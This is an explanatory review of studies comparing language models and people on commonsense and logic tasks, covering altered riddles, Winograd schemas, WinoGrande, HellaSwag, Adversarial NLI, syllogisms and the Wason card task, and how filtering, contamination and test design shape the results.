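# Comparing language models and humans on commonsense and logical reasoning: adversarial tests and cognitive tasks

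## What these studies compare and how the tests are built

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers compare them with people on problems in common sense and logic. A high score doesn't prove that a model can reason, because the enormous amount of text it learned from may have included the same problem or one much like it. Researchers therefore choose or alter the problems so that a solver who relies on memory or surface cues will get them wrong. The better studies also test people on the same items.

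One such problem starts from an old riddle in which a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, which removes the trick because Monday is three days after Friday. The study altered 30 riddles this way and gave both versions to nine models and 100 adults. The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while the adults got 50.5% and 80.5% right. In nine out of ten of their errors on the altered riddles, the models gave a trick answer to a question that didn't need one. These results leave open whether a model that solves the original has a skill that carries over to new problems or something narrower that works mainly on riddles it has already been exposed to.

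### Models, prompts and repeated answers

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose settings developers adjust until it predicts text well. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. After this initial training, developers usually train the model further to follow instructions. The text a user gives the model is called the prompt.

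A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Users first got models to write one by adding a phrase like "think step by step" to the prompt. Reasoning models have had extra training to write these steps without being asked. Each token a model writes becomes input for the next, so writing out steps lets it do more computation before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point to theoretical work showing that a standard model that must answer at once cannot solve many problems that need several steps in sequence. A report that a model failed is therefore incomplete unless it includes how much reasoning the model was allowed to do. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models with extended reasoning off, and the same models might do better with it on.

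Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Researchers therefore use repeated sampling, giving the model the same item many times and counting the correct answers. Fascendini and colleagues gave each item ten times. People remember an item, so they cannot be retested in quite the same way, and human scores usually come from many people who each answer once. A model score of 80% on an item means that the model misses it a fifth of the time, while the same human score may mean that a fifth of people always miss it.

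### Adversarial datasets and cognitive tasks

An adversarial dataset is a set of test items that researchers chose or wrote because models get them wrong or because shortcuts a model might use lead to wrong answers. The easiest way to build one is to run a model on a large existing set and remove the items it gets right, which is called filtering. The best-known filtering algorithm works in rounds and uses many small classifiers to test the items.

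Researchers can also ask people to write new questions that a model cannot answer. The writer submits a question, sees at once whether the model answers it correctly, and tries again if it does. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) is a collection of this kind, whose organisers accepted a question only if at most three of five current models solved it. They also barred tricks such as naming a variable π so that a model mistakes it for the number.

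The remaining method is to alter existing items, and researchers call each alteration a perturbation. Some perturbations should not affect an item's difficulty. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is always Alice's sisters plus Alice herself. One version of GPT-4 tried each variation 60 times. It was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. Other perturbations reverse the right answer, as in the cowboy riddle. The original and altered items then form a minimal pair, and a solver who relies on the general look of the text will get one of them wrong.

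Tasks from experimental psychology are built around controlled comparisons, not around items chosen because somebody failed them. The experimenter varies one factor, holds the rest constant, and measures the difference between the conditions. To test whether belief interferes with logic, for instance, she writes two arguments of identical form, one with a believable conclusion and one with an absurd conclusion. If people accept the believable one more often, they show a content effect, meaning that the subject matter has influenced a judgement that should depend on form alone.

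Unlike a set of hard questions, the same design can show where a model's difficulty lies. Nezhurina and colleagues kept Alice's family the same and changed only the question, asking how many siblings Alice has, or how many brothers her sister has. Most of the 2024 models they tested then scored close to 100%, including some that had failed the original completely, so trouble with family words or addition could not explain the failures. In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues found with *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of elementary questions, that current models almost always solve simple logical deductions, the category on which their human participants did worst.

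### Correctness, robustness and fit

Researchers can measure several things from the same answers. Correctness is the share of answers that are right. Robustness is keeping the right answer when an item changes in ways that should not matter, and reliability is giving it on every repeated attempt. A high average score can hide a lack of robustness or reliability. For example, a model that answers a question correctly on 90% of tries will get four in a row right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), if the tries are independent. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) therefore separates poor performance from performance that looks adequate but is unstable.

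Model-human fit is how closely a model's pattern of answers matches the human pattern, whether or not the answers are right. The invented results below show why accuracy is not a substitute for it.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 6 of 8 |
| System A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 6 of 8 |
| System B | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 6 of 8 |

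Two systems can have the same score even if one makes errors similar to people's and the other fails on items people find easy. Similarly, in the riddle experiment, models averaged 67.9% and people 65.8% over both versions combined, but the models tended to err on one version and people on the other.

Counting how often two solvers agree is not enough to detect this. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they still agree on 90.5% of items (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), a calculation from *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models. Researchers comparing image classifiers with people in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) corrected for this with a statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

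$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

In the table, chance agreement with people is 0.625 for both systems. System A agrees with people on every item, so its kappa is 1. System B agrees on half of them, so its kappa is about −0.33, below the 0 expected from unrelated errors. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that kappa cannot be high when the two accuracies are far apart, and that it is undefined when neither side makes any errors. The second limit starts to matter as models approach perfect scores.

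Models' judgments can also be compared with people's on tasks that have no strictly right answer. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o's ratings of sentences' naturalness correlated at 0.89 with people's. When an image accompanied the sentence, models' ratings shifted towards the middle of the scale, while people's hardly did.

A model can fit human reasoning poorly and still have the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that adds by a general method different from the one people use. That model can add, whereas one that relies on a giant table of memorised sums cannot, even if both give the same answer to every sum in the table.

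### The argument from a harmful change

Most conclusions from altered items rest on one argument:

1. If a system has the general skill, an irrelevant change to the problem should not hurt its performance.
2. This change is irrelevant, and it hurts the system's performance.
3. So the system lacks the general skill.

Nezhurina and colleagues use this reasoning to infer a general deficit from the Alice results. The logic is valid, but the argument can still fail at three points.

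**An edit can change more than intended.** It can make a problem harder or leave it with two defensible answers. In one of the original riddles, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, his son and his grandson. The altered version has four fish, and the intended answer is four people, but three people could also have one fish each, with one left over. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per item. When they found that some altered riddles still had valid trick solutions, they accepted those as well, and their result held under both ways of scoring. They also consider the objection that looking for a trick is reasonable if nearly every text that looks like a riddle needs one. They reply that a solver who reads the content would notice when no trick is needed.

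If people's performance drops along with a model's, the drop cannot show that the model lacks a skill people have. Checking this requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same items under stated conditions, and some tests have none. *BrainBench* (2026) uses questions meant to be trivially easy for people but includes no controlled human study. Intuitions about what people find easy can be unreliable. Kelly and colleagues picked 315 candidate questions that looked easy for anyone, and individual human answers to them were right 80.3% of the time. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls judging machines against an inflated picture of human competence "anthropofabulation", a term that *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies to tests of grammar. The riddle study does not have the problem of a shared drop, since the same alteration worsened the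 models' performance and improved people's.

Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance on a particular occasion. A model may have the competence a test is meant to measure but fail because the test also requires another skill, called an auxiliary task demand. In Millière and Rathkopf's example from grammar, researchers can show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask it to reply 1 or 2 for the better sentence, or they can check which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. Models often do better on the probability check, so part of their failure on the explicit question comes from how they are tested. A shortage of computation can also be mistaken for a lack of competence. One experimental model filled a blank in a sentence about glow sticks and jars wrongly after a few internal steps and correctly after more.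 Unequal conditions can mislead in the same way, as when people get instructions and practice trials and models get neither, a problem that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises.

### Contamination and selection

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. Classic psychology tasks are especially likely to be contaminated because textbooks and papers have reprinted them for decades. Contamination usually inflates scores, but it can lower them on altered items. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that recall contributed to the models' errors on altered riddles. Researchers protect a test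 by writing new items and keeping most of them private. Kelly and colleagues, for example, released only 112 of their 544 questions.

Keeping test questions secret does not remove the effect of selecting questions that a model got wrong. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 ordinary questions correctly, and researchers build a new test from the 50 it missed. Based on those answers, the model scores zero on the new test, even though its accuracy on ordinary questions is still 95%. If the misses were random errors, equally likely on every question, the same model would score about 95% on the new test in a second run.

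Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect of adversarial filtering on a standard set of sentence pairs, where the solver decides whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. Most of their 18 models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filter, and a model nearly always dropped several places when the filter was built on it. Human annotators had disagreed more often on the items that survived the filtering.

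Selecting only the questions a model gets wrong also selects faulty questions. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review 152 questions from three physics benchmarks on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. In 148 cases, the question, the answer key or the grading was at fault. Physics problems are harder to write and mark than riddles, so the share may not be the same for riddles.

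Researchers can also select questions by how well people answer them. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and later dropped those that fewer than three of four people solved. This selection builds in some gap in people's favour, and they warn that the set is not a sample of everyday queries. The bias is strongest for the models used to select the questions. Sixteen of the 18 models they later tested came out after the questions were finished, and the best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

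## Pronoun puzzles: Winograd schemas and adversarial filtering

The best-known minimal pairs in AI research are Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. The name comes from Terry Winograd, a computer scientist whose 1972 thesis contains the original example. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed them as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. They disliked the Turing test because a program can do well in it by joking and dodging questions. A schema has only two possible answers, and one of them is plainly right:

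- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too small.

"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random. Guessing scores about 50%, and so does any method that ignores the changed word. For example, a program that always picks the first noun gets only one sentence in each pair right.

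A program could still exploit the changed word itself. If a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program needs to know only that "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Levesque and his co-authors therefore ruled out such sentences and replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They called the remaining schemas "Google-proof". Words like "given" and "received" appear in similar contexts, so counting words in a huge collection of text should favour the same answer for both, although the right answer changes. To beat chance, a solver would have to work out, for example, that an object won't fit if it is too big or its container is too small. This argument holds only if nobody has posted the answers online.

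### How models passed

The only contest took place in 2016. In a qualifying round before the schemas, six programs answered 60 pronoun questions taken from existing texts. The best program scored 58%. According to the organisers' web page, also called *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, they gave no prizes and held no second round.

Language models then made fast progress with a simple method. Researchers put each candidate in place of the pronoun and checked which version the model gave a higher probability. They also fine-tuned models, training them further on problems of the same kind. Fine-tuning took BERT, Google's 2018 language model, to about 72% in May 2019. That November, *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reported 90.1% with RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. People had scored 92.1% in an earlier study and scored 96.5% in the *WinoGrande* study.

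*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), which two of the challenge's inventors helped write, concluded that success on the schemas is "not a surrogate for the ability to do commonsense reasoning". It cites an earlier finding that word association alone solves 37 of the 273 standard sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs to be repaired, and people usually speak of repairing roofs, not trees. This flaw can't explain much of the rise in scores, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%.

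Contamination is a more serious problem for later models. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites a count that found 58.2% of the schemas in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. But the best reason to accept the conclusion of Kocijan and colleagues is that a few hundred sentences about pronouns test only a small part of common sense. A high score on them would be weak evidence about the rest, even if the model had reasoned its way to every answer.

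### WinoGrande: deleting predictable questions

Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that their own 90% overstated what RoBERTa could do. They paid crowd workers to write 77,000 new questions in pairs, with a blank instead of a pronoun, and kept the 53,000 that passed a check by three other workers. They then removed questions with a filtering algorithm called AFLite:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, then discard those 6,000.
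2. Use this model to turn each of the other 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
3. Pick 10,000 questions at random and train a linear classifier on them. This is a very simple program that multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. Let it predict the answers to all the questions outside its training set. Do this 64 times, with a new random 10,000 each time.
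4. Score each question by how often the classifiers that had not trained on it got it right:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{all predictions}}$$

5. Delete the 500 highest-scoring questions, or fewer if fewer than 500 score at least 0.75.
6. Go back to step 3. Stop when a round deletes fewer than 500 questions or when fewer than 10,000 remain.

In the first round, a question falls outside the training set about 50 times out of 64. If the classifiers answer it correctly 40 of those times, the question scores 0.8 and is a candidate for deletion.

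The idea is that a linear classifier can't reason about the situation in the sentence, so if it predicts the answer, it must be using some pattern that reveals it. In one deleted pair, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was weak in one sentence and strong in the other. A solver can match the negative word to the person in the negative role without knowing anything about climbing. In a pair that was kept, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school in one sentence and more in the other.

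This reasoning has a weakness, because the embeddings come from a model that had just been trained on the same task. If RoBERTa had solved a question properly, its embedding might contain the answer, and the algorithm would delete that question too. AFLite therefore removes questions that are easy for RoBERTa, whether the reason is a superficial cue or real competence. It also splits up pairs, so about a third of the 12,282 remaining questions have no partner and lack the protection that made the original schemas attractive.

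RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test after training on about 41,000 questions, including those the filter had removed. The human score of 94.0% comes from the majority vote of three workers per question. If workers make errors independently, three workers who are each right 85% of the time will reach a correct majority 94% of the time. The researchers had also kept only questions that most of the three checkers answered correctly. A typical person working alone on unselected questions would probably score below 94%.

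### HellaSwag: replacing the wrong endings

In HellaSwag, the solver reads the start of a video caption or a how-to article and picks the best of four endings. Its predecessor, *SWAG* (2018), used a language model to write the wrong endings and a set of simple classifiers to screen them for stylistic cues. The classifiers' accuracy fell from 60% to near chance, which seemed to show that no such cues were left. BERT then scored 86.7%, close to the human 88%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT still scored 74.8% when it saw only the endings, because it had mostly learned to tell human writing from machine writing.

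Zellers and colleagues rebuilt the test with stronger models. GPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote the wrong endings, and BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, learned to tell them from the real ones. The software replaced the fakes that BERT-Large spotted easily, repeating the process over many random splits of the data. Crowd workers then reviewed the results, and the researchers replaced any fake that seemed realistic to a person. Unlike WinoGrande's filter, which removes whole questions and leaves the text of the rest unchanged, HellaSwag's keeps each question and changes its wrong answers.

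| Test | People | Best model at release | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 94.0% | 79.1% (RoBERTa) | 91.2% (UNICORN, 2021), 87.5% (GPT-4, 2023) |
| HellaSwag | 95.6% | 47.3% (BERT-Large) | about 92% (Qwen 2.5 32B) |

The UNICORN score comes from Kocijan and colleagues and the GPT-4 score from Gevers and colleagues. GPT-4 was given only a few examples in its prompt, whereas RoBERTa had been trained on tens of thousands. HellaSwag's human score is also a majority vote, this time of five people. Zellers and colleagues extrapolated from 2019 models that human-level performance would take a billion hours on a single graphics card unless algorithms or hardware improved. Both did, and the gap between models and humans nearly closed within a few years.

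### Adversarial NLI: people against the model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used people instead of a filter to find examples that were hard for a model. Each crowd worker got a short passage and a target label, then wrote a sentence that the passage made definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, depending on the label. Workers had up to five tries to fool the model in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people checked each sentence that fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements. In one case, a news story described a crowd chanting the name of a goose that had run onto a rugby field. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. That follows from the story, but the model classified it as "neither".

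After each round the researchers trained a stronger model on the new sentences and started again.

| Round | Model under attack | Sentences that fooled it and passed the check | Average tries per passage | Its score on that round's test | Best score after training on all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 3.4 | 0% | 73.8% (RoBERTa) |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 8.1% | 6.4 | 19.3% | 50.7% (XLNet) |
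| 3 | RoBERTa, retrained | 8.6% | 6.4 | 20.4% | 48.3% (XLNet) |

Chance accuracy is 33%. The attacked model scores 0% in round 1 because the test contains only its errors. In the later rounds, each sentence was tested against one of several RoBERTa models, picked at random, so the scores are not exactly zero.

The drop in the success rate from 18.3% to about 8% is good evidence that the models became harder to fool. The low test scores are weaker evidence about the models' understanding because of how the test questions were selected. A RoBERTa model trained and tested without the passages scored 46.3% in round 2 and 42.8% in round 3, only about two points below the version given them.

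### What filtering costs

Filtering does remove shortcuts. When Sakaguchi and colleagues gave RoBERTa only the words right around WinoGrande's blank, it scored 50%, which is chance. But a filter can catch only the cues its own model can detect. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the hidden-opening experiment on HellaSwag with newer models. Qwen 2.5 32B picked the right ending about 70% of the time without seeing the opening, almost as often as BERT had on the test HellaSwag replaced. One fake ending, for example, recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" seats, which a reader can reject without knowing what came before.

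When Chizhov and colleagues removed the opening of each question, 68% of answers across ten models stayed the same. They take this as a sign that the test measures common sense poorly. It doesn't show that models ignore the opening when they have it, because reading the whole question and picking the least absurd ending often lead to the same answer. Qwen scored about 22 points higher with the whole question than without the opening.

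**Filtering also makes a test especially hard for the model used as the filter.** In Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa beat XLNet, which was fine-tuned on the same data, by about six points on the round that people wrote to fool BERT. XLNet was ahead on the two rounds written to fool RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in other tests that people wrote to fool a model, and they advise against using that model to measure how hard the test is. The effect isn't always large enough to change the ranking. BERT-Large filtered HellaSwag's endings and still had the best score of any model at release.

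**Mislabelled questions tend to survive filtering.** If the answer key is wrong, classifiers that predict the true answer count as mistaken, so the question gets a low score and AFLite keeps it. If 2% of the 47,000 questions that went into AFLite were mislabelled and all 940 survived, they would make up nearly 8% of the final 12,282.

Audits give a rough idea of how bad the problem is. Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash review all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set, and compared a sample of its judgements with people's. It found the wrong ending marked as best in 1.1% of questions and more than one correct ending in 8.0%. A perfect solver guessing between two good endings in that 8% would score about 95%, so differences between models scoring above 90% mean little. Gevers and colleagues rejected 82 of WinoGrande's 1,267 validation questions, or 6.5%, for faults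 such as bad grammar or an answer that word statistics give away. In Adversarial NLI, an expert flagged 3% to 4% of a sample as ambiguous or debatable. The hand-written schemas had few faults by comparison. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took a set of 200, checked those that at least one model got wrong, and found five badly written questions and no wrong labels.

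Gevers and colleagues also reworded the WinoGrande validation questions so that the blank came last. All ten models in their main comparison did worse, with Llama 2 70B falling from 78% to 70%. Memorisation of WinoGrande doesn't seem to be the cause, because most of the models trained on a public collection that contained none of the questions also did clearly worse on the reworded versions. On a sample of 100 original Winograd schemas, which are widely available online, Llama 2 70B fell much further, from 88% to 66%.

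The experiment changed the scoring method as well as the wording, so the drop doesn't show that these models had learned the wording and not the skill. For the original questions, the researchers filled in each option and measured the probability the model assigned to the words after it. For the reworded ones, they measured the probability of the option itself. They suggest that this change may explain the drop. They had no human scores on the new wording, and they tested only open models from 2024 or earlier.

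Vendrow and colleagues describe a pattern that most of these tests have followed. Models start below 50% and climb to between 90% and 95%, then researchers blame the remaining errors on bad labels and move on to a harder test. Zellers and colleagues expected this and recommended building a new dataset with the latest models each time. Vendrow and colleagues instead cleaned up old tests to see whether the remaining errors were real, and found that some were. One of the Winograd questions they kept says that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea because "it" got full of ink. Most of the models they tested in January 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered incorrectly.

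## Syllogisms and the card selection task

A reader who wants to solve a Winograd schema has to use what they know about trophies and suitcases. In a logic problem, the same kind of knowledge can get in the way. Compare two arguments:

- All students are readers. Some readers write essays. So some students write essays.
- All students are readers. Some readers are professors. So some students are professors.

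Both are syllogisms, arguments in which two premises connect three groups and a conclusion links two of them. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Neither example is valid. The readers who write essays might all be non-students, just as the readers who are professors usually are. But people accept the essay argument much more often, because they already believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this kind of content effect "belief bias". The examples are adapted from *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), which cites a 1983 experiment in which people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

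The psychologist Peter Wason published another famous test of this kind, the card selection task, in 1968. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

The answer is D and 7. The D card breaks the rule if its other side shows a number other than 3, and the 7 card breaks it if its other side shows a D. The 3 and F cards can't break the rule, whatever is on their other sides. Most people choose D, but then choose 3 far more often than 7. Even mathematicians solved an abstract version less than half the time.

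In another version of the task, each card stands for a person, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The rule is that anyone who drinks alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Many more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same, with beer in place of D and 16 in place of 7. Familiar subject matter doesn't always help this much, and several studies found poor results even with plausible rules.

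### New questions for people and models

To avoid contamination, Lampinen and colleagues wrote new puzzles. They also added an easy task about comparing sizes and other properties.

| Task | Content supports the right answer | Content conflicts or is arbitrary | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are smaller than seas | If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are bigger than seas | If vuffs are smaller than feps, then feps are bigger than vuffs |
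| Syllogisms | Valid and believable, or invalid and unbelievable | Valid and unbelievable, or invalid and believable | The same forms with invented nouns |
| Cards | Clients who go skydiving must have a parachute | Cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion | Cards with more bem must have less stope |

The syllogisms came in 12 sets of four. Each set used the same three groups in valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions, so the choice of words could not bias comparisons between conditions.

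The researchers tested five models that are now obsolete: Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 (a version of PaLM 2 trained further to follow instructions), and GPT-3.5. In the main experiments, the models wrote no intermediate steps. The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the permitted answers. For the syllogisms and the card selection task, they also corrected for the model's bias towards certain answers regardless of the question.

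In 2023, 625 adults in the UK each answered one question from each task. Because they did so badly on the card selection task, the researchers recruited 360 more people and offered them 50p for a correct answer to it. The bonus made no clear difference. People and models had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess had a one in six chance of being right.

On the comparisons, people and models were nearly always right, and content had no detectable effect on accuracy. On the syllogisms, people and all five models did better when belief pointed to the right answer. The appendix to the preprint, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022, later revised), contains the figures for three of the models:

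| Model | Belief and logic agree | Belief and logic conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% |
| PaLM 2, medium | 85% | 27% |
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% |

When belief and logic conflicted, the medium PaLM 2 scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, so its answers depended mostly on whether the conclusion was believable, not on whether it followed from the premises.

People and the three other models also tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises, but logic affected their answers more when the conclusion was unbelievable. Chinchilla and the medium PaLM 2 showed no such difference.

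Models also tended to do better on the same syllogisms as people. When people scored 10 points higher on one syllogism than on another in the same condition, models scored about 5 points higher on it. Accuracy was similarly correlated on the comparisons, but not on the card problems. Models were also more confident on the syllogisms and comparisons that people answered quickly.

### Where people and models differed

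People as a whole did no better than chance on the cards. To see whether some did better, the researchers separated the slowest 15%, who had spent more than 80 seconds on the problem. The preprint's statistics give these estimates for a typical rule:

| | Arbitrary rule | Realistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Faster people | 8% | 12% |
| Slowest 15% | 16% | 38% |
| Guessing | 17% | 17% |

The faster group scored below chance because its errors were systematic. The slower group's advantage doesn't prove that extra time helps, since people who are more motivated or better at logic may also take longer. The slower group also gave only 129 answers to these two kinds of rule.

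The larger models generally outperformed people on the card selection task. All five models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, though the difference was only borderline significant for two of them. People often mistakenly chose the two cards that the rule mentions, D and 3 in Wason's version, or both cards for the same half of the rule, such as D and F. Models made these mistakes less often than people did, but they more often paired an irrelevant card like F with one of the numbers.

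This difference in errors is less robust than the shared advantage for realistic rules. When the researchers used the probabilities without their correction, some models' errors looked more like human errors, and the large PaLM 2 scored above 75% on every type of rule. The advantage for realistic rules remained in every model that beat chance.

A variation of the task gives another reason to doubt that realistic rules help models and people in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues joined halves of different rules to make absurd ones, such as a rule that passengers who travel outside the US must have received a medical degree. People did poorly on these, but models still scored well above chance, and the PaLM 2 models did better than on the sensible rules. Familiar components seem to have been enough to help the models, at least when the rule didn't directly contradict what they had learned.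 When a rule required skydivers to have a wetsuit instead of a parachute, models fell to about chance.

### Shared errors on neutral syllogisms

People also make logical errors that belief can't explain. Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, studied these errors using syllogisms about unrelated groups such as hunters, analysts and swimmers. They covered all 64 combinations of premises and compared four sizes of PaLM 2 with 139 people from an earlier experiment. Both people and models chose from eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows", and the prompt told the models to think step by step.

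In 27 of the 64 combinations, at least one conclusion follows. For these, people chose a correct conclusion about half the time, and the best PaLM 2 model about 75% of the time. The combinations that were hard for models were also hard for people, but larger models solved several that most people got wrong.

Some errors were so consistent that the researchers call them fallacies. Given that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. That doesn't follow, because an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. Only 3% of people's answers gave the valid conclusion, that some chemists (the bakers) are not artists. The PaLM 2 models showed this fallacy and the two other strongest human ones. As with people, the order of the terms in the premises influenced which conclusion the models chose.

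**The models' higher accuracy disappears when the other 37 combinations are included.** The correct answer to these is "nothing follows", which people were reluctant to choose and models almost never chose, so the models' accuracy on them was close to zero. A model that scores 75% on 27 combinations and zero on the other 37 gets about 32% overall. The test conditions may partly explain this result. Models had only 75 tokens for their reasoning and answer and, unlike people, no practice phase. Eisape and colleagues were also able to get models to answer "nothing follows" by using a different method.

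### Belief bias in newer models

In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, first released in December 2025, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 more recent models. They wrote 40 syllogisms and used four versions of each: the original, one with the premises swapped, one with nonsense words, and one with both changes. They call an item congruent when belief and logic support the same answer and incongruent when they conflict. They measure bias as accuracy on congruent items minus accuracy on incongruent items.

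| Model | Congruent | Incongruent | Bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | +31.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | +1.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 |

The figure for Llama is misleading because the researchers counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. By their totals, 64 of the 82 congruent items were invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 incongruent ones. A program that always answered "invalid" would therefore score 78% on congruent items and 26% on incongruent ones, which would look like a belief bias of 52 points even though the program ignored believability.

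Llama also rejected too many arguments, but to a lesser degree. It recognised 91% of the invalid arguments but only 47% of the valid ones. Those rates alone would produce a bias of about 23 points, so belief accounts for perhaps 8 or 9 of the measured 31.6. Gemma instead accepted too many arguments, which alone would produce a bias of about −25 points, so its measured −13.7 probably includes a belief bias of about 11 points in the usual direction.

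Gemini 2.5 Pro made too few errors for either habit to matter much. It also gave the same answer to the ordinary and nonsense versions of a syllogism almost 99% of the time, so its answers didn't depend on familiar subject matter.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, avoided the imbalance by using 1,280 syllogisms, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. They measured the effect of a conclusion's truth separately for valid and invalid arguments, then averaged the two. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, recognised 100% of valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of those with false conclusions, a difference of 39 points. It recognised invalid arguments more often when their conclusions were false, by about 31 points, so the average effect was 34.8 points.

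The effect fell to 9.6 points when the model wrote a chain of thought before answering. In Qwen3-14B, a smaller but newer model, it fell from 21.3 to 1.4 points. Comparing Llama 3.3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore mixes differences in general ability with differences in the amount of reasoning, because only Gemini is a reasoning model.

### Validity and truth inside the model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias inside the models. Each layer of a language model represents the text it has read as lists of numbers. The researchers averaged the lists for arguments the model labeled valid and subtracted the average for arguments it labeled invalid, which gave a direction from "invalid" to "valid". They found a direction from "false" to "true" in the same way, by asking the model about single statements such as "some dogs are cats".

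The two directions were similar, scoring between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two Qwen models on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction had little in common with the directions from two control tasks, where the scores were between −0.17 and 0.13. The control tasks were to judge whether a request was harmful and which of two categories was broader.

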